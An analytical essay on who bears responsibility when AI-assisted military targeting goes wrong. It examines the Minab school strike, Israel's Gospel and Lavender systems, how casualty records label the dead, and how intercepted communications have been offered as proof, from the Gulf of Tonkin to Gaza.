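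The mission's finding of recklessness is the most contestable part. In the passage Reuters quotes, the mission attributes awareness of a substantial risk to "the US", but a criminal court would need to know which person was aware of it. The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed but did not order the strike, and the officers who approved it may have believed the label. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission "could have said more to make a convincing case".

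Someone could still have been reckless without knowing anything about Minab. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 entries in a targeting database are civilian sites with outdated military labels. An officer who approves one unchecked target has a 0.3 per cent chance of approving a strike on a civilian site. A commander who orders strikes on 1,000 unchecked targets should expect about three such mistakes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent. Nobody has published the real error rate, but a commander who knows that the labels are old and the checks are limited can foresee that some labels will be wrong. It is much less certain that a court would accept awareness of that general risk as recklessness about one particular school.

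### The unpublished report

The Pentagon's full inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. In mid-October, Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates to announce.

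The elections have passed, and by early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the report. Its findings are known only through anonymous officials, who may have disclosed them selectively.

Congress may not be able to force publication soon. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a provision in the House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon still describes the inquiry as ongoing, and the provision would send the report to the committee, not to the public. The Senate's draft also contained language to compel release, but negotiators had not yet agreed on a final text.

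Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered the inquiry, also heads the command that carried out the strike. He promised Congress transparency in May.

### The responsibility gap

When a machine contributes to a death, it may be hard to find anyone who can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow was writing about future weapons that learn from experience and choose their own targets. If one of them did something that would be a war crime, its programmers may have warned the army of its limits and could not have predicted what it would learn. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target, and blaming him seems less fair the more independent the weapon is. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that an army can fight justly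 only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The Minab strike does not fit this argument well. On the published evidence, people wrote the wrong label and failed to correct it, and people had the authority to refuse the target. Maven did not have the independence that creates Sparrow's responsibility gap.

The case is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each person's share looks too small to blame them for. Bloomberg's sources describe many small decisions and no single catastrophic one. They say an analyst left a note in the wrong place, nobody updated the database, planners worked in a hurry, and a reviewer who might have objected no longer had a job.

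That makes responsibility hard to apportion, but people are still responsible. Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams, the administration demanded the pace, and someone was in charge of two intelligence systems that did not share information. An inquiry with access to the records could find out who that was, what they knew about the problem and whether anyone had asked them to fix it. If the responsibility gap persists at Minab, it will be largely because the Pentagon has kept those records secret, and explaining that requires no theory about machines.

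### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite danger, that someone who had little control over what happened will take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and they lost control.

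"Humans, not AI, are to blame" could create a crumple zone, but only if the inquiry blamed a junior analyst who had minutes to check a target and looked no higher. The phrase also covers the people who set that time limit. The report is unpublished, so no official account blames any operator.

In November, Iran's embassy in South Africa published the names and photographs of two US naval officers and threatened to find them, according to VietNamNet's *Iran dọa săn lùng 2 sĩ quan Mỹ*, which cites Fox. Iran accuses them of ordering the launch. Even if that is true, a ship's officers normally fire at coordinates that others have chosen and reviewed, and nothing published suggests that these two knew the target was a school. Like Elish's operators, they were close to the harm but had little control over the mistake. Unlike those operators, they are being blamed by an enemy government, which has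 no interest in protecting Palantir or the Pentagon.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone also applies in reverse at Minab. When officers say they expected Maven to flag the old intelligence, blame that might otherwise fall on them shifts to the software. Software is convenient to blame because it cannot be disciplined or dispute anyone's account, although its logs might contain evidence against that account.

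### Responsibility for the choice of system

Many lawyers and philosophers reply to Sparrow that commanders remain responsible for the systems they choose to use. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that military hierarchies already divide responsibility for soldiers' actions and can do the same for machines. Commanders decide where a weapon may operate and under what limits, so they can be held responsible for those decisions even if they did not foresee a particular death.

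This reply fits Minab better than either of the other theories. A commander who relies on software to catch outdated intelligence should first find out whether it does. If he never asked, he must answer for that ignorance too, much as the Nuremberg judges told generals who had failed to demand adequate reports. Lawfare argues, in response to politicians who call the strike a mistake, that failing to take the necessary precautions, such as keeping lists of protected sites up to date, can break the law even if nobody meant to hit a school.

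The weak point is the word "choose". The Pentagon made Maven a cornerstone of its operations within about a year, so an officer at Central Command could hardly have declined to use it. Nor did he decide that the civilian-harm team should have one member. He could have refused to approve a target without a recent image, and he may be to blame if he had the authority and time to do so. The people above him who required the system bear most of the responsibility for choosing it, and they also have the most control over whether the report comes out.

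## Insider accounts of target-generating systems and of how the dead are labelled

As with the target list that included the Minab school, most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from anonymous sources. Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, reports that describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel, which gives these sources an obvious reason to withhold their names.

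An insider can reveal that a system exists, how his unit used it and what his superiors told him about its accuracy. His account is much weaker evidence of how often something happened across a whole army, because he may have spent the war in one operations room. He may also be repeating a figure from a briefing. If five colleagues heard the same briefing, a reporter who interviews all six has only one independent source for the figure.

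Wide coverage of an insider account corroborates it less than it seems to. Many outlets repeated the best-known account, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the article named none of its sources and that Fortune could not verify what they said. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's own version used the same sources. An account is more credible if the army has confirmed part of it, or if a second newspaper has found different people who describe the same thing. Some claims about Israel's systems have such support, but the most important numbers do not.

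### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published with Local Call in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described Habsora, or "the Gospel", a decision-support system that recommends buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army itself had announced the system a few weeks earlier. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army's target machine generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas staff had sometimes produced only 50 a year in Gaza.

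Dwoskin describes software that searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm looked for a fabric that militants used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. An analyst reviews each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank, the army's list of places and people it may attack.

Insiders criticise how targets are reviewed. One former officer told +972 Magazine that a person looks at every target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another source said staff worked through a checklist and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the army's claim that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, along with critics' warning that it might be "providing a technological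 justification for the killing".

Some of the sources had worked in earlier wars on what the army calls "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings. They said the file on such a building usually recorded some link to Hamas, such as an office on one floor, but the main purpose of the attack was to harm civil society. A former intelligence official said every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to make a high-rise a target can find a way. If he is right, finding a link gives no reason to attack one building rather than another.

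Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters in October 2023 that every attack on neighbourhoods full of power targets had a legitimate military target. He and the sources could both be right, because a building may have contained a Hamas office even if planners chose it for another reason. The office would then be in the file before the strike, but would not be the reason for the strike.

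### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a second system, which marks people instead of buildings. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked with AI to find people to kill. In their account, the process worked like this:

1. Staff gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.
2. The software picked out characteristics those people shared, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.
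3. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women.
5. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the man entered his family's home.
6. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit, and the air force bombed the house.

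According to Dwoskin, a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom he calls B., said this was the peak. The number depended on the threshold for marking someone, and the army lowered that threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The army denied that such a kill list existed.

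B. is a fairly persuasive witness to how little checking there was, because he defended the system. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source, who also described minimal checks, thought they were reasonable for junior militants. Neither had the motive to exaggerate that a horrified whistleblower might have.

The sources also disagreed about the limit on civilian deaths for each junior militant, which one remembered as 15 and another as 20. Their dates are harder to reconcile. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but a source called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another source said officers put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking system a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If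 E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was nearly over when the approval came. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many people on it the army attacked.

### What the sample could not measure

Before that approval, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, which means the system had wrongly marked the other 10 per cent. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people.

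That estimate could easily be too low. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, and a person can work for either without being a fighter. One source complained that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as operatives. B. took the 10 per cent to mean people outside the military wing altogether, but he may have misremembered the test as stricter than it was.

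Insiders also said that Lavender's list reached 37,000 people at its peak, which makes it hard to believe that the test of its accuracy was strict. If 90 per cent of those people were correctly marked, the system had identified 33,300 members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Even with Islamic Jihad's fighters included, Lavender would have had to find nearly every member of both groups. More likely, the peak list was less accurate than the sample, or "affiliated" covered many people who did not fight.

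A sample taken at one threshold cannot give the error rate at another. Only the first row of this table relies entirely on reported figures.

| Assumption | People wrongly marked, out of 37,000 |
|---|---|
| The sample's 10 per cent applies to the whole list | 3,700 |
| The same, allowing for chance in a sample of 300 | About 2,500 to 5,000 |
| One in nine of those "affiliated" was not a fighter | 7,400 |
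| 10 per cent error in the first 20,000, then 25 per cent after the threshold drops | 6,250 |

The staff also had to use the army's own files to decide who was affiliated. If they consulted the phone records and chat groups used to produce the score, they would tend to agree with it even if it was wrong.

They also could not measure mistakes that happened later. B. said most of Lavender's errors occurred when a marked man had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. This could happen even if every name on the list was correct. The 3,700 also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people whom Lavender had marked correctly. The army did not count their deaths as errors, because officers had accepted them in advance.

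### The army's reply

In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli army called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm in each case. It added that commanders judge proportionality on the information available before a strike rather than on the results, which is the correct legal test.

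The denial that a system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's public remarks. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with lists of known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the decisions. He was talking about the war of May 2021, so the system may not have been Lavender. But three people told Dwoskin that Lavender, which she dates to 2020, also estimates how likely each person is to be a militant. The claim that the system makes such predictions is the best-supported part of the insiders' account.

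Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, looks for a way to reconcile the insiders' account with the army's. They could both be true, since much of the army's statement concerns its directives. A directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure listen to a voice for 20 seconds and count that as one. To refute the sources, the army would have to release the logs of what its analysts opened before they approved each target.

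RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims, including +972's, unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The army has shown little interest in doing so. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* records that the organisation sent it detailed questions in May 2024 and received no reply.

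### Seconds, minutes or hours

In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets that the account of seconds-long reviews "was likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence human commanders had chosen to accept, and they cite Dwoskin's investigation.

Dwoskin supports only part of this. She reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so checks cannot all have taken 20 seconds. But two people told her that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all. Another person familiar with the system said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male,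 as B. had told +972.

The accounts most likely differ because practice varied between units and from week to week. Nobody has published figures on how many targets were reviewed for three minutes, how many for five hours and how many with a quick check of a voice. B.'s account could still be true if commanders chose the level of confidence, because they may have decided that a high score and a male voice were enough. The short review would then have been their policy. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine also attributed the deaths in Gaza to human decisions.

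One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks by saying that there is no time in war to build a case against every target. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock. Half of them, working twelve-hour shifts, could have spent an hour vetting each of the 37,000 men in about three weeks. That would have slowed the bombing, but the sources considered most of these men unimportant, so the army could have waited.

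Senior commanders could not easily notice weak checks. A former senior military official said the reports commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Another former official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew. A commander could therefore believe that two sources confirmed each other when both were outputs of the same software.

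The public evidence has hardly improved since. Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services in September 2025, after +972 and its partners reported on the unit's archive of intercepted calls, but this revealed nothing about Lavender's accuracy. Researchers writing in 2026 still had to rely on newspaper interviews from 2023 and 2024.

### Military-age men

Logs of every review would show how carefully officers checked. To know how often they were wrong, someone has to establish who each dead person was, and armies sometimes presume this instead of investigating it.

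In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times that President Barack Obama had adopted a disputed method of counting deaths from strikes against al-Qaeda and its allies. According to several administration officials, the method in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent.

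Counterterrorism officials defended the method to the newspaper as simple logic. They argued that al-Qaeda is secretive, so people who travel with one of its senior members are probably up to no good. That guess is reasonable for armed men in a truck heading for the border, but much weaker for men at a market or in the house next door. Other officials were uneasy, and one complained that colleagues counted corpses without really knowing whose they were.

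The government later denied that it had such a rule. In July 2016, the Director of National Intelligence published casualty figures and stated that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government did not consider everyone near a target to be a combatant. The Director reported that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

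That denial could be true even if most unidentified men were counted as combatants, and the practice may also have changed after 2012. The release gave only totals, without names or a list of strikes, so outsiders could not check how the dead were labelled. It also excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

### "Enemy killed in action"

In October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a collection of secret American documents and the most detailed leak on the subject. Some covered Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets.

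The Intercept's anonymous source said that the military recorded the unintended dead as "enemy killed in action" unless evidence emerged after a man's death that he had not been a fighter. The documents support the numbers and the existence of the category, but the rule for applying it relies on the source's word. Some of the 165 or more unintended dead may well have been fighters travelling with the target, so presuming that all of them were civilians would be just as wrong.

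The Pentagon declined to discuss the classified documents. In 2021 Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who had served in Afghanistan, pleaded guilty to leaking secret documents, which press reports identified as the Drone Papers. The case is good evidence that the source had real access. But prosecutors did not need to establish, and did not establish, whether he had described the labelling rule correctly.

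### The Gaza casualty database

An Israeli intelligence database applied a stricter rule, and it produced a much lower count of dead fighters than the army's public claims. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the result of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian in August 2025, reports the figures as they stood that May. Intelligence officers had listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as killed, 7,330 of them certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's health authorities had counted at least 53,000 dead by then, as Middle East Eye (2025) notes. If everyone the database did not name was a civilian, the civilian share was

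(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83 per cent

The headline's "at least" is too strong. The army must have killed some fighters it could not name, and if there were 5,000 of them, the share would fall to about 74 per cent. But the official toll omits bodies still under the rubble, and counting them could raise the share. The army has called the health ministry's data inconsistent, although +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the army relied on those figures almost exclusively.

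A source familiar with the database said each death listed as certain had a specific piece of intelligence attached to justify the entry. The three outlets obtained the numbers but not the names or that intelligence, so they could not check any entry. The intelligence may also show only that a man is dead. The evidence that he belonged to Hamas depends on how his name first entered the database, which nobody has disclosed.

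Israeli politicians and generals had publicly claimed to have killed as many as 20,000 fighters. One intelligence source who had accompanied troops told the outlets that people were "promoted" to the rank of terrorist after their death. He said that if the brigade's reports were true, the army would have killed 200 per cent of the Hamas operatives in the area. Even allowing for exaggeration and double counting, a brigade that reports killing more fighters than there were has mislabelled some of the dead. Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025) quotes a retired Israeli general who saw "absolutely no connection" between the announced numbers and events.

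The army did not at first dispute the figures when +972 and Local Call asked about them. It later told the Guardian that they were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not specify which figures or which systems it meant. It could answer the criticism by publishing its own count and the rule for putting a dead man on the list.

### How a label can protect the method behind it

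A presumption about the dead can distort an army's view of its own accuracy. The mechanism would work in these steps:

1. A strike kills several men whom nobody has identified, and staff record them as enemies.
2. The label stays unless someone finds evidence to clear them, and nobody has much reason to look.
3. Analysts calculate the share of civilians among the dead from these records and get a low figure.
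4. The army cites that figure to defend its way of choosing targets, and may relax the checks.
5. If staff also use the dead "enemies" as training examples, the software will look for more people like them.

Suppose an army kills 300 men, 120 of them civilians, and later evidence clears one civilian in 20. The record then contains six civilians, a rate of 2 per cent when the true one is 40. More generally,

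recorded civilian share = true civilian share × chance that a dead civilian is cleared

The recorded share of civilians among the dead cannot exceed the chance that a dead civilian is cleared, which here is 5 per cent. An army that killed only civilians would still report that 95 per cent of the dead were enemies.

Recording unidentified men as unidentified would prevent this. If the army in the example could positively identify 90 of the 300 as fighters and six as civilians, an honest report would have to give the civilian share as between 2 and 70 per cent, which would be embarrassing to announce.

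The full mechanism is an inference, since no published source documents every step for any one system. The evidence is most complete for the American strikes. The New York Times suggested that the counting method might partly explain officials' claims of very few civilian deaths, such as Obama's adviser John Brennan's 2011 statement that there had not been a single collateral death in almost a year. Neither the newspaper nor The Intercept's source showed that such claims led anyone to relax the checks, or that software learned from the labels.

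Staff arrived at Lavender's 90 per cent figure by checking a sample of people on the target list, not from records of the dead. A loose definition could still have inflated it. If the staff used "Hamas operative" as broadly as the people who trained the system, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The army has not disclosed which definition they used.

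## Intercepted communications offered as proof

Armies rarely publish the intelligence behind a label such as "Hamas operative". When they do, they often release a recorded call or a captured document. People tend to trust such material more than a spokesperson because it was not meant for outsiders. But the public still relies on the army for the translation, the date, the speakers' identities and the assurance that no other recording contradicts it. American analysts made serious mistakes on most of these points in 1964.

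### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, fired on radar contacts that their crews took for another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the bombing of North Vietnam in response, and Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him legal cover to escalate the Vietnam War.

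*Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study by the NSA historian Robert Hanyok, established from 122 intelligence reports and other records that there was no second attack. North Vietnam's navy had spent the night of the supposed attack salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. The NSA published the study in a classified journal in 2001. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, credits its release largely to Matthew Aid, who requested it in 2004 and alerted the New York Times.

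The first mistake came before the shooting. American marines at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted part of a message about "military operations" by three boats and sent an urgent warning that these boats would attack the destroyers. The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long movement or voyage. Navy analysts in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling a damaged boat, but they gave their report a lower priority, and it went out about two hours after the destroyers stopped firing. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the marines' warning was only an interpretation.

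Hanyok's study makes it possible to follow the day in Washington time:

- **07:40.** The marines' warning arrives.
- **10:00.** The Pentagon receives the destroyers' message that they are under attack.
- **14:00.** By now, Johnson has approved air strikes. At about the same time, Admiral Ulysses Sharp phones from the Pacific to say that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful".
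- **14:33.** The NSA issues a translation of what looks like a North Vietnamese report on the battle.
- **Just before 17:00.** Defense Secretary Robert McNamara meets the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they conclude that the attack took place.
- **19:00.** The order to carry out the strikes reaches the Pacific command.
- **22:30.** The first aircraft take off.

The 14:33 translation came too late to influence Johnson's approval of the strikes, so it could justify that decision only after the fact. But he could still have cancelled the strikes for another eight hours, and the translation was part of the evidence for going ahead with them. His officials used it to settle their doubts, and two of the five pieces of evidence that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed came from it.

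The NSA's translation may also have been wrong. In it, the North Vietnamese reported that they had "sacrificed two ships", but the Navy's analysts in the Philippines had written "two comrades". Nobody can now check which was right, because the Vietnamese text is missing from the NSA's archives. Officials seem to have known that the wording was ambiguous, since Johnson wrote in his memoirs that his experts had told him the phrase could mean two boats or two men.

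The North Vietnamese had logged the message for transmission only about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Someone first had to write it, encipher it and probably send it through another station, so Hanyok thinks the original report dated from the start of the shooting or earlier. The message mentioned two comrades and damaged aircraft, which fit the fighting of 2 August. Hanyok faults the NSA's analysts for not drawing attention to these times. Officials received the translation a few hours after the shooting and assumed it described what had just happened.

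The NSA had also joined two messages. The second, which the Navy intercepted minutes after the first, had its own file number and described aircraft falling into the sea, though the North Vietnamese had probably seen American flares. Some analysts had been unsure whether the material concerned 2 or 4 August. They chose 4 August because of when the Navy had intercepted it, a decision Hanyok calls a "coin toss".

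The selection continued for months, although these errors could all be those of tired people in a crisis. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports relevant to the supposed attack, but the NSA's official chronology, finished in October 1964, used only the six that could suggest North Vietnamese aggression. It left out the reports about the salvage work. An earlier NSA summary quoted a message as "Khoai had met the enemy". The original, which the Navy intercepted after the supposed battle, was an instruction about what a torpedo boat must do when it met the enemy. The NSA also ignored a North Vietnamese message of 6 August that reviewed the fighting on 2 and 5 August and mentioned none on the 4th. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, the NSA gave them material from the chronology.

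Hanyok thinks the staff believed in the attack and explained away the evidence against it. He calls the selection of evidence deliberate, but does not accuse anyone of inventing intercepts or giving in to political pressure. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that no attack took place. But Giles was writing to refute some of Hanyok's other statements, as Hanyok notes in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). McNamara had cited the intercepts to Congress. In a press report reproduced in Açık Radyo's *Vietnam Study, Casting Doubts, Remains Secret*, he said nobody had ever told him that they might have been altered. If that is true, he could have sincerely defended the decision with evidence that others had already filtered.

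### The Unit 8200 archive

The NSA's analysts had dozens of reports to choose from, whereas Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly has hundreds of millions of calls. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, the unit began storing recordings of the mobile calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank make each day in 2022. Before that, it had to choose in advance whom to record. Officers can now go back to the earlier calls of someone who has only just attracted their interest, and the technology would also let them do this after the person's death.

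The Guardian's sources said the unit typically keeps calls for about a month, but can keep them longer. Leaked Microsoft files show that Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the newspaper equates to about 200 million hours of audio. But even if the unit did record a million calls every hour, and each lasted two minutes, a month's calls would total only 24 million hours. So either the unit keeps many calls for much longer than a month or much of the data is something else. The Guardian notes that some of it may belong to other military units.

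If the unit does delete most calls after a month, an analyst who searches a dead man's calls in the first week can save one about rifles, while the harmless calls around it are deleted on schedule. An investigator who starts work in the second month cannot hear the saved call in context.

The Guardian's sources said some people in the unit claimed that it had used stored calls to blackmail people in the West Bank, detain them, or justify killing them afterwards. One officer said that colleagues find "the excuse" in the calls when they lack a good reason for an arrest, but the claim about killings is second-hand and includes no name or date. If that claim is true, the method would be a poor test of guilt, because a search of thousands of calls will usually find something suspicious even about an innocent person. The unit also has software that rates the risk of West Bank text messages based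 on suspicious words, which would make such a search easier.

In Gaza, by contrast, the sources said officers used the calls to research and identify bombing targets. One said officers planning to bomb someone in a crowded area would examine the calls of people nearby. Officers who did this were gathering evidence before a strike, and might have learned that families were next door. How they used any such information is unknown. Several sources also insisted that the archive had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

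*Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, states that the system's outputs "have been used to justify arrests, blackmail, and lethal strikes". The entry presents an anonymous claim as fact and drops the distinction between the West Bank and Gaza.

The army told the Guardian that it follows international law and works with companies under legally supervised agreements. After publication, it added that Microsoft does not help it store or process data and has not in the past. Microsoft says it did not know what the unit stored. The army did not deny in that later statement that the unit keeps an archive of calls or searches it after killings.

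### The Legitimization Cell

*‘Legitimization Cell’*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, cites three intelligence sources who said that Israeli military intelligence set up a unit of that name after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said the unit looked for material that would improve Israel's image abroad, such as evidence that Hamas used schools and hospitals, or that Palestinian rockets had misfired and killed civilians. They said it also looked for links between Gaza's police and the October attack that could be used to justify targeting the police, and for journalists it could present as Hamas operatives.

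One source said the unit got its instructions when foreign criticism of Israel on a particular subject grew. If the media were reporting that Israel killed innocent journalists, the source said, there was a push to find one "who might not be so innocent". By August 2025, the Committee to Protect Journalists had counted 186 journalists and media workers killed in Gaza since the war began. Proof that one of them was a fighter would be relevant to whether his killing was justified, but would not help justify the other 185 killings.

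Two sources said the unit had wrongly presented a journalist as a member of Hamas's military wing. One said colleagues had been eager to mark him as a target and had described him as a journalist by day and a platoon commander by night. Someone eventually realised he really was a journalist, and the army did not attack him.

After publication, official security sources confirmed that military intelligence had set up research teams to expose what they called Hamas's lies. The sources said the teams aimed to reliably and precisely discredit broadcast journalists who were really part of Hamas, and that the teams play no role in selecting individual targets.

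There is therefore good evidence that such teams exist, but their motives and their influence on targeting remain disputed. The case of the wrongly accused journalist is consistent with the officials' reply, because a research team can call someone a target without having the authority to put him on a list. But a label could still influence whoever has that authority. None of the three sources described a strike that resulted from the unit's work.

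### Ismail al-Ghoul and Anas al-Sharif

The army has publicly defended killing two Al Jazeera reporters by citing captured or declassified material. This table is based on +972 Magazine's account of both cases.

| | Ismail al-Ghoul | Anas al-Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Death | July 2024, with his cameraman, in Gaza City | 10 August 2025, with five other journalists |
| Public accusation beforehand | None reported | October 2024, as one of six Al Jazeera journalists the army called operatives |
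| Army's claim afterwards | Member of the military wing and of the Nukhba, its elite force | Hamas terrorist posing as a journalist |
| Content of the material | He received a military rank in 2007 and joined seven years later | He joined in 2013 and was active until an injury in 2017 |
| The most it would prove if authentic and accurate | Hamas listed him as a member in 2021, the date of the document | He was a member from 2013 to 2017 |

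The army released the document on al-Ghoul a month after his death and said it came from a Hamas computer. At least one entry, for 2007, is almost certainly wrong, because al-Ghoul was ten years old that year. Genuine records also contain clerical mistakes, so the error does not prove that the document was forged. But the army's case depends on the record being accurate, and an error in one entry is a reason to want support for the others. The original computer file could help, as could other people's entries on the same list, which might contain similar mistakes.

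An investigator would also need to know whether an analyst had read the entry before the strike. Even if one had, a list from 2021 could not establish what al-Ghoul was doing when he died three years later. It would be some evidence that he was still a member, but its strength would depend on how often members leave.

Al-Sharif's case is different because the army accused him publicly ten months before it killed him, so it did not invent the reason after the strike. The accusation could still be false, and al-Sharif denied it. According to +972 Magazine, nobody has independently verified the documents. If they are accurate, they suggest that he had not been active since 2017, and membership eight years earlier would not make him a fighter whom an army may attack.

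When +972 Magazine asked about the strike, the army repeated that it had attacked a terrorist operating under the guise of a journalist, and said it does not deliberately harm uninvolved people or journalists. It listed "additional intelligence information" among the steps it had taken to protect civilians, not as evidence of who al-Sharif was. The army may have more recent intelligence that it cannot release without exposing a source. In that case, the public can learn little about its reasons from the documents it did release, and cannot assess the better evidence.

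Lack of time would be a weak excuse for any gap in that evidence. Al-Sharif reported regularly from Gaza City and his whereabouts were well known, so the army had ten months to find out what he was doing in 2025. In July, the army's Arabic-language spokesperson, Avichay Adraee, published three videos attacking him after he wept on camera while covering hunger in Gaza. That month, the Committee to Protect Journalists warned that it feared for his life. The videos make it reasonable to ask whether the army killed him for his reporting, but they do not prove it. An investigator would need the target nomination and the messages around it to answer that question.

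### The al-Ahli recording

On 17 October 2023, an explosion at the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City killed a disputed number of people. Gaza's health ministry put the toll at 471 and blamed an Israeli strike. Israel denied responsibility rather than justifying a strike, saying that Palestinian Islamic Jihad had misfired a rocket and that the toll was far lower.

The next day it released a recording of a call. Firstpost's *‘Shot from cemetery on Israel, but rocket misfired, fell on us’* (2023) describes two people discussing a rocket that was fired from a cemetery and fell on the hospital. Israel Hayom's *The smoking gun* (2023) presented the call as proof. The +972 Magazine investigation reports that the Legitimization Cell had found the call among the intercepts, and that people in the army considered its release a victory.

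Most outlets reported that the speakers were two Hamas operatives. But according to Misbar's *Doubts Arise Over Israel's Published Call Attributed to Hamas Members* (2023), official Israeli accounts, including that of the army's Arabic-language spokesperson, described them as a former Hamas activist and a Gaza resident.

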